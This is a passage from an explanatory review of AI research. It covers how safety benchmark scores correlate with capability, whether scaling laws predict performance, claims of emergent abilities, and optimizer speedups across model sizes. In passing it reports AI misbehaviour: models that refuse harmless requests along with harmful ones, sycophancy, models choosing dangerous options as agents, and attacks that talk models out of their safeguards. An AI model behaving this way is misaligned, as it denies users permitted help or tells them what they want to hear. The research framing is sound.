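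Ren and colleagues then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. They called any correlation below 0.40 low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
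|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| RMS calibration error | Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | 0.20 |
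| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability. A benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether it did. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that give enough information to answer and others that don't. The correlation with capability was 0.77 for the first set and −0.37 for the second.

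Calibration shows how a safety score can end up measuring capability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of two terms. One is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and the other gets smaller as the model answers more questions correctly. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, so it mostly measured capability. The first term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

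This matters for persistence because a safety score driven by capability may persist without any lasting progress specific to safety. Suppose we put all scores on a common scale and write a model's safety score as S = bC + u, where C is capability and u is the part of the score that capability doesn't explain. If u is unrelated to capability, the correlation between early and late safety scores is

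b² × (persistence of C) + (1 − b²) × (persistence of u).

With b = 0.8 and a correlation of 0.9 between early and late capability, early and late safety scores have a correlation of 0.58 even if u doesn't persist at all. A developer whose models kept leading on such a benchmark might only have kept leading in capability. In that case, users could still benefit from models that give fewer false answers, but it would be a mistake to credit the developer's safety methods or to expect them to help a rival's model of equal capability.

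The adjustment can also reveal progress that the raw score doesn't show. If models tend to become more sycophantic as they become more capable, a method that keeps the sycophancy score constant across two generations is doing something useful.

### What critics and later studies found

The adjustment has a weakness that Carhart's doesn't share, because an AI developer produces both the capability and the safety of its models, whereas a fund manager doesn't produce the market's return. More capable models usually come out later and may have had more safety training. If so, subtracting the effect of capability would also subtract some of the effect of that training. A reader raised this objection under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online post in which the *Safetywashing* team summarised its findings, and added that anyone could change the correlations by choosing different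 models. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations weren't causal and might not hold for models trained with new safety techniques, but still considered them a practical starting point and thought the method made most sense for models with similar training.

Another reader pointed out that a high correlation does not measure the size of the effect. If every model scores between 70 and 72, capability may explain their order perfectly and still affect scores much less than a good safety method would. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since one that returned random numbers would have a correlation of about zero.

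Researchers also disagree about what the capability score measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors extracted from benchmarks in this way are mostly proxies for model size. In his statistical model, size influences several separate capabilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. This model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on principal components. The dominant component is also weaker in more recent data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it explains about half of the variance, and that a smaller second component separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. The Claude models are good at working as agents but less good at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI also warns that including models from many different years inflates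 the correlations, because very new models outrank very old ones on almost any test.

The main finding has nevertheless held up in a larger study. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability than with one another, and some of the correlations with capability were negative. Refusal benchmarks did not follow this pattern. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

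Results from agent benchmarks are less settled. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made the adjustment by removing the part of each safety ranking that scores on two knowledge tests could predict, then comparing what was left. After the adjustment, models that carried out fewer harmful tasks in one test, AgentHarm, still tended to be better at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards in another. The correlation was 0.72, with a wide plausible range (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, but differences in knowledge can't easily explain the correlation.

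Other recent tests show little relation between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous options when working as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of advice on situations involving human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. These results fit Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between knowing what is right, which improves with capability, and tending to do it, which may not.

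A more capable model should sometimes score worse on safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may be able to help design a weapon when GPT-2 could not. A score adjusted for capability would not count this against GPT-5, but the danger to the public is the same whatever caused it. Researchers who want to know whether a safety method works should use the adjusted score, and people deciding whether to release a model should use the raw one.

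### Where the analogy fails

Testing a method on a larger model differs from testing a fund in a later year. A team chooses the size of its next model and can train several sizes in between, whereas a fund faces new market conditions each year that nobody controls. A method may also fail in larger models for a systematic reason, such as correcting a weakness that only small models have. It would then fail every time, even though its early success wasn't luck.

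AI researchers can also rerun their experiments. A team can train the same model with and without a method, using the same data and several seeds, to study the method's effect directly. Finance researchers can't repeat 2008 with a different manager running the same fund, so they have to infer causes from factors. AI researchers have this advantage mostly with models that are cheap enough to train twice.

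Unlike fund returns, benchmark scores have a maximum. Once most models score close to 100%, their order is mainly noise, and the scores can fail to show a real difference in ability. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks for this reason.

There are also few independent developers. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and a test of recognising harmless behaviour, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Those 18 came from only eight organisations, and the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which organisation was left out. Models from one developer share data and methods, so their results, like those of funds with the same style, are not independent.

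Finally, investing is close to zero-sum when researchers measure funds against the market. Before costs, one investor can beat the average only if another falls behind it. But AI models can all become safer, or all become more dangerous, without changing rank, so a test that only ranks models against their peers would miss either change.

### How to run a persistence test

A sound test settles the following points before anyone looks at the later results.

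1. Define the population. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, for example, studied 92 open models and admitted only those that developers had trained from scratch, with a standard design and published figures for size and training data. A test of methods should list every method the team tried, and a test of released models should record which ones share a developer.
2. Choose the measure. The researchers should say whether they are testing level, order or gap, and pick a benchmark with room for improvement and little noise. For a safety score, they should report the raw result and the result after a stated adjustment for capability.
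3. Calculate the chance baseline. This means running the ordinary recipe with several seeds, and repeating the early test at the same size to see how well it agrees with itself. The early winner then needs new runs, because the result that made it the winner is biased upwards.
4. Decide how to count dropouts. Crashed runs, withdrawn models and unusable answers should stay in the total. If their results are unknown, researchers can calculate the outcome twice, once assuming the best and once the worst. Wang and colleagues did this for one benchmark on which some models gave valid answers less than half the time.
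5. Write down which results would count as persistence, which as failure, and which as undecided. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, set such rules before measuring how much training it takes to correct unsafe behaviour in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For sycophancy, the estimate suggested that the work grows more slowly than the model, but it was too uncertain to meet the rule, and Canale recorded the result as undetermined.

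## Can a large model's performance be predicted from small ones?

AI developers often try to forecast a model's level of performance, whereas finance researchers don't expect the level of a fund's return to last. Before paying for an expensive training run, developers want to know what loss and benchmark scores it will produce. Their forecasts have worked much better for loss than for benchmark scores. Researchers disagree about whether this is because large models gain some abilities suddenly or because benchmarks measure gradual progress poorly.

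### Scaling laws for loss

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and then extend to larger ones. The simplest version for loss is

L(C) = A/C^α + E,

where C is compute, and researchers choose A, α and E so that the formula matches the small runs. E is the irreducible loss. It would remain even with unlimited compute, because a text can usually continue in several reasonable ways. The rest is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows, and α determines how quickly.

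Suppose E is 1.8, α is 0.1, and a small run has a reducible loss of 1.0, for a total loss of 2.8. With ten times the compute, the reducible loss falls to 10^−0.1, or 0.79. With 1,000 times the compute, it falls to 0.50, for a total of 2.3. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining reducible loss. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the reducible loss forms a straight line, which is easy to extend.

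The further researchers extrapolate this kind of law, the more the forecast depends on E, which is hard to estimate from small runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted it to several samples of 128 runs each, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near those sizes, but their values for E varied greatly.

### From the first scaling laws to GPT-4

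Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, data or compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting performance. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Their formulas had no E, and their α for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%.

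Kaplan and colleagues also used these laws to advise developers with ten times the compute to make their models about 5.5 times larger but train them on only 1.8 times as much text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model Kaplan and colleagues had trained.

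The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted a formula that separates model size N from training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, the model and its training text should each be about 3.2 times larger.

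They tested this with the amount of compute used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Their fits implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would be better. In one of their three methods for estimating the best size, the largest runs used about 1/190 of Gopher's compute. They then trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. This confirmed the prediction that Chinchilla would be better than Gopher, but not that its 70 billion parameters were the best size, which another of the three methods put at 40 billion.

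Hoffmann and colleagues traced Kaplan's error partly to the way his team measured short training runs. The team planned all runs for the same length and used losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. A checkpoint partway through a long run has a higher loss than a finished run on the same amount of text, so short training looked worse than it was. This bias was probably largest at small compute budgets, where it favoured small models trained for longer, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, and the trend in the best model size bends slightly as compute grows.

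A smooth loss curve didn't guarantee a good estimate of the best model size for a given amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that it grows as about C^0.50. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the first exponent implies a model 155 times larger and the second implies one 32 times larger.

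OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more direct test of predicting the level of performance. The company forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula with an irreducible loss to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results from that run, and reports that the forecast was highly accurate. But the report shows the result only in a chart and doesn't state the size of the error.

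OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest tasks and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it forecast the logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on each task, averaged over the group, rather than the usual score, which is the share of tasks solved. The forecast was very accurate for the group OpenAI chose to display and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest tasks. The method required every small model to solve each task at least once in many attempts, so it couldn't forecast abilities that the small models didn't have at all.

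### From loss to benchmark scores

Researchers often forecast a large model's benchmark score in two steps. They predict the model's loss from its size and training data, and then predict its score from that loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 16 small models that together used 1% as much compute as the two large ones. The loss in this study measures how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer, which is closer to the benchmark than loss on general text.

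To get from loss to accuracy, they used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. It can be written as

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which it has made half of that gain, and k is the steepness of the curve.

Suppose guessing scores 25%, a perfect model scores 100%, L₀ is 1 and k is 6. Cutting the loss from 2.0 to 1.6 raises accuracy only from 25% to 27%. Cutting it to 1.2 adds another 15 points, and cutting it to 0.8 adds another 40. If all of a team's small models have a loss above 1.6, their accuracy will show almost no trend to extrapolate, even though their loss is improving steadily.

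Bhagia and colleagues got the following results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Measured (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | 11.1 |

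On the two ARC benchmarks, which contain school science questions, the errors from the method's two steps added up. The forecast loss was too high, and the sigmoid gave too low a score even for the true loss. Results on these benchmarks also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints. Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks on which the small models' scores didn't rise steadily, which probably made the method look somewhat better than it is.

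The models' ranking was easier to forecast than their scores. The forecasts ranked the 13-billion-parameter model above the 7-billion-parameter one on all eight benchmarks, and it scored higher on seven. But this is an easy test, since the larger model also had more training data.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that some abilities can't be predicted from the performance of smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. On some tasks, models score near zero or near chance until they reach a certain size, above which they do much better. If such abilities can't be predicted, a developer could train a model with a dangerous ability after seeing no sign of it in smaller ones.

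Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, and the scorer gives credit only if every token is right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the per-token accuracy to the power of ten.

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
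|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the all-or-nothing score leaps from 3% to 82%. A small test can also hide early progress. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would get about one answer in 1,000 right, so it would probably score zero on a test with 200 questions. (Mistakes aren't really independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge, but they found that the approximation matched the published jumps reasonably well.)

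The researchers tested the argument on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy, which counts only fully correct answers, appeared to jump as the models got larger. But when they scored the same answers by how many digits or other tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing accuracy score. They also reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% of the claims used one of two all-or-nothing scores.

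This is good evidence that a score can jump without a sudden change inside the model. But the jump can matter in practice, because a program with one wrong token may not run. The score is also harder to forecast than the smooth quantity behind it. If a team predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.97 and the model reaches 0.98, the team will expect a score of 74% and get 82%.

Some jumps also remain under smoother scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two benchmarks, MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which also accounts for the probabilities of the wrong answers. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. Du and colleagues therefore proposed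 defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

Such a threshold would make abilities more predictable once a team knows where it is. If a large model and a small model trained for longer both reach the threshold, they should gain the ability at about the same loss. But the team can find the threshold only by training some model past it.

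*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the statistical test for emergence that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used in part of their review. The test divides the range of scores by the median change from one model to the next. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence even though the last step is a jump of 70 points. The test could therefore miss real jumps, though this objection doesn't affect the arithmetic experiments.

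### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Multiple-choice results are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong one 0.01. These probabilities are low because the model could write many other things. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. It is twice as likely to write the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong option a higher probability.

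Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how the choice of score affects predictability in five families of models. For each question in ARC-Challenge, they calculated the correlation between compute and the probability the models assigned to the correct answer. About 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring answers only as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Results were similar on the other eleven benchmarks.

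Using the Brier score instead of accuracy didn't restore the lost predictability, so a smooth score isn't always enough. This may help explain why Du and colleagues still found thresholds with the Brier score. Averaging over many questions removes some of the noise, but a forecaster may still need to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with model size.

### How many benchmarks scale predictably?

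A model's average score over many benchmarks can be much easier to forecast than its score on a single benchmark. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They forecast the loss of two large runs to within 0.7%, using 300 times less compute than either run. They also forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average rate of wrong answers on 17 tasks with a relative error of 0.05%, using 20 times less compute than that model's training run.

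That 0.05% error was unusually low for the method. The error was 2.9% for a model of the same size trained on a different text collection, and 3.6% for another model. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. On individual tasks, the error for the 6.9-billion-parameter models ranged from 2% to 82%. Gadre and colleagues had chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because a small model already did clearly better than chance on them.

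Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough as loss fell for a simple formula to fit them well. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. To compare models trained on different text collections, researchers must measure their losses on a common text, and the choice of text can change which collection looks better. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on a collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner on the reading test CoQA than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on program code, the order reversed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but improved smoothly in those of Magnusson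 and colleagues, who used more answer options and somewhat different models.

Most of the 46 tasks had no steady trend, which is good evidence that a team should check for one on each benchmark before relying on a forecast. The 39% figure is weaker evidence of the share of all abilities that are predictable, because some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for models of this size. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, had no trend in Magnusson's models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but it had one in Gadre's models, whose losses covered a wider range.

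### Getting more information from small models

Several studies from 2026 suggest that small models contain more useful information than ordinary benchmark scores show. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made hard benchmarks easier by giving models hints about the solution. They showed the model the beginning of a worked solution, showed it the solution with some words hidden, or mixed its predictions with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Models that scored near zero without hints then scored above zero, and their scores rose smoothly with the size of the hint.

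The researchers fitted one sigmoid to compute and hints together. In simplified form, it is

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^−(β₁ log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃)),

where H is the amount of help. If β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 4, for example, a hint of 0.5 raises accuracy as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. To forecast a large model's ordinary score, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero.

They tried this on a family of models called Delphi, trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. The largest scored 25.9% on the maths problems in GSM8K. A hinted law fitted to models with at most a thousandth of that model's compute predicted its score to within 3 points, while an ordinary law missed by 13. The ordinary law still missed by 12 points when it was fitted to models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute. Across all the model families and benchmarks in their main comparison, hints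 cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

That comparison favours hints somewhat, because it excluded cases in which every model already scored above zero without help. The method also requires worked solutions. Only one of the five families was designed for studying scale. Random variation between seeds had a large effect on accuracy. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several seeds for most training budgets, but 10.2 points with only the original seed.

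*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also uses worked solutions, but it measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution, without asking the model to solve the problem. For example, it checks whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. A weak model may predict some steps of a solution that it couldn't have produced.

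The researchers used these measures to forecast a 7-billion-parameter model's final scores on ten benchmarks from checkpoints in roughly the first eighteenth of its training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 from compute. In a separate test on 18 finished models, a combination of the measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with results on hard reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.36 for general loss. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the measures can forecast a large model's score from smaller models, because the forecasts all came from one training run and the second test covered only the models' order, not their scores.

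Even tiny models may help predict a larger model's loss if researchers tune them carefully. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they couldn't see a reliable law. With 64 combinations, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger model's loss well. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

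An extensive search at this size is practical, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. Some failed forecasts from small models may be due to poor settings rather than a real change with size. However, the researchers warn that loss is a good guide to ability only among models trained on the same data.

### When larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, contrary to what most forecasts assume. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and its result, and must judge whether the person was right to take the bet given what they knew at the time. In the examples before the question, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the question itself, a good bet loses or a bad one wins.

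Earlier models got worse at judging whether a bet was a good decision as they got larger, but OpenAI reports that GPT-4 reversed the trend. It compares this with a similar finding by Jason Wei and colleagues, who described such curves as U-shaped. One plausible explanation is that small models mostly guess, medium-sized ones learn the misleading pattern that winning bets were good decisions, and larger ones can work out whether the bet was actually good.

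A team that extended the trend from the small models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse than those models, so it would have been wrong about the ranking as well as GPT-4's score. The power laws and sigmoids in this section always move in one direction, so they can't predict a U-shape. A more flexible formula could fit one afterwards, but if every small model is on the downward part of the curve, their scores don't show whether or where it will turn. The opposite mistake is also possible, if an early improvement later reverses.

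### Which levels persist

The level of the loss is what small models predict best, provided that the training recipe and the type of text stay the same. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of models that needed 300 times more compute to within 1%. But their errors were often large when they trained models on English web text and measured the loss on program code. Even a 0.7% error can matter to a developer choosing between training methods. With Kaplan's α of 0.05, reducing the loss by 0.7% takes about 15% more compute, so an error of that size could hide the whole advantage of a method that saves 10% of compute.

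A large model's average score on suitable benchmarks can also be predicted from small models, though less reliably. On a single benchmark, an error of a few points is good, and errors of ten points or more occur even when small models improve steadily. Scores are hardest to predict on benchmarks where the trend later changes direction or where all the small models score no better than chance, although hints may help in the second case.

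The absolute scores that the K2 Team forecast for its two mixtures of training text therefore deserve some caution. Van Adrichem and colleagues' hinted law was off by as much as 6.6 points on one benchmark, nearly three times the gap between the two mixtures, over an increase in compute about half as large as the K2 Team's. The K2 Team averaged over many benchmarks, which should reduce the error, and an error shared by both forecasts wouldn't have changed which mixture it chose.

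## Do faster training methods keep their advantage in larger models?

When developers compare two training methods in small models, they expect the faster one to keep roughly the same advantage in large ones. The best evidence on this comes from optimizers, because many research teams have compared the same few at several model sizes.

An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change a model's parameters after each batch of text. The training program first calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. AdamW, the usual optimizer for most of the past decade, keeps a running average m of each parameter's recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Leaving out a small constant, it then updates the parameter w by

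w ← w − η × m/√v − η × λ × w.

The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and training recipes usually lower it towards the end. Dividing by √v makes all the parameters move by similar amounts, whether their gradients are large or small. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter a little at each step.

Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's weights as one matrix. A layer's averaged gradients mostly point in a few directions, and Muon rescales the update to be equally strong in every direction. SOAP and Shampoo also use the matrix structure, so researchers call all three matrix-based optimizers.

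Researchers measure a method's advantage by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method reaches a given loss with compute C and the new one reaches it with C/f, the gain is f. A gain of 1.4, often called a 1.4× speedup, means the new method needs 71% of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain as a function, f(C), because it may change as models get larger.

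### A twofold speedup that shrank

Developers of new optimizers have often reported that theirs train models up to twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made AdamW about twice as fast.

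They therefore tuned eleven optimizers separately, including AdamW. In six of the experiments that needed less compute, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They then retuned only the settings whose best values depended on model size or the amount of text. They did this for models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, trained on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. For a few optimizers, they also trained models with 1.2 billion parameters, using settings extrapolated from the smaller ones. A full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003, so the extrapolation worked well for AdamW at least.

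No optimizer trained models more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. The matrix-based optimizers did best, at about 1.3 times as fast in models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only about 1.1 times as fast and no longer produced better benchmark scores. Muon, one of the matrix-based optimizers, averaged 67.0% over ten benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trends in loss to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

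The ranking of the optimizers also changed with the amount of training. Muon was best with up to four times the usual amount of text, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, did better with eight times as much. The loss curves of two optimizers could also cross several times within a single run as the learning rate fell. A high learning rate keeps the parameters fluctuating, and lowering it reduces the loss by different amounts for different optimizers. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs. Kaplan and colleagues had also reached a wrong conclusion about the best model size by relying on unfinished runs.

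In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters and found partly different winners. AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW, did best at the largest size. Wen's team hadn't tested AdEMAMix but had found MARS slower than Muon. Wen's team attributes the disagreement mostly to batch size. Both AdEMAMix and MARS smooth out noise in the gradients, which helps most when each step uses little text. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 131,000 tokens or fewer, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. But the 720-million-parameter models had batches of a million tokens, so batch size can't explain the whole disagreement. For those models, Wen's team points to learning rates that were too low, some of them carried over from smaller models without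 retuning.

A modest increase in model size wouldn't have revealed some of the changes in ranking that Semenov and colleagues found. The training methods ranked almost the same at 210 million parameters as at 124 million. But at 720 million, Lion and Signum did worse than AdamW, although both had beaten it in small models with large batches. Run length also affected the ranking at this size, with SOAP beating AdamW in short runs but losing to it in the longest one.

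### Why the settings have to change with size

An optimizer can also lose its advantage because its settings no longer suit the larger model. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, using four model sizes from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at the smallest size and used formulas to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for the larger sizes. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a roughly 1.4-fold gain over AdamW at every size. When they used the same settings for all sizes, the gains quickly shrank.

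Their formula for the learning rate comes from Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP. One way to make a model larger is to make it wider, so that each layer takes in more numbers. The layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A training step changes the weights so that their effects on the output mostly add up instead of cancelling out. If the layer is four times as wide and each weight changes by the same amount as before, the layer's output changes about four times as much. A learning rate that was ideal for the small model can then make the large one unstable. μP adjusts the learning rate so that one step has about the same effect on a layer's output at any width.

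AdamW moves every weight by a similar amount, so its learning rate should fall to a quarter when the width quadruples. Muon already limits the combined effect of its update, so in most layers its learning rate can stay the same. Weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction η × λ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should be inversely proportional to width for all the optimizers they tested. AdamW's falling learning rate already reduces the fraction, so λ can stay constant, but with Muon λ itself has to fall. When they scaled Muon by a rule that works well for AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters was below 1.1.

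This may explain part of the shrinkage that Wen's team saw. They adjusted AdamW's weight decay as models grew, but not Muon's, because a single value had seemed good enough for Muon in models of up to 520 million parameters.

Slightly unsuitable settings can have a large effect on the estimated gain, because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to C^−α, then a small change in loss is equivalent to a change in compute of

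dC/C = −(1/α) × dL/L.

With Kaplan's α of 0.05, reducing loss by 2% is equivalent to using about 40% more compute (2% ÷ 0.05). (This formula is an approximation for very small changes, and the exact calculation gives about 50%.) With the same exponent, gains of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by only about 1.2% in loss, so imperfect settings could explain the whole disagreement between the two teams.

Qiu and colleagues tried halving and doubling their settings for the larger models and found no improvement. But they trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while the gain of 1.1 came from models trained on eight times as many, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

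A follow-up by some of Wen's team also suggests that weight decay was part of the problem. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again had a gain of about 1.1. With Hyperball, the gain was 1.2 to 1.3 and grew with longer training. Hyperball did slightly worse than weight decay at first and overtook it only as the learning rate fell, so a comparison partway through training would have favored weight decay. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) uses a similar constraint and reports a further gain of 1.58 over a strong version of Muon, with a learning rate tuned only on the smallest model.

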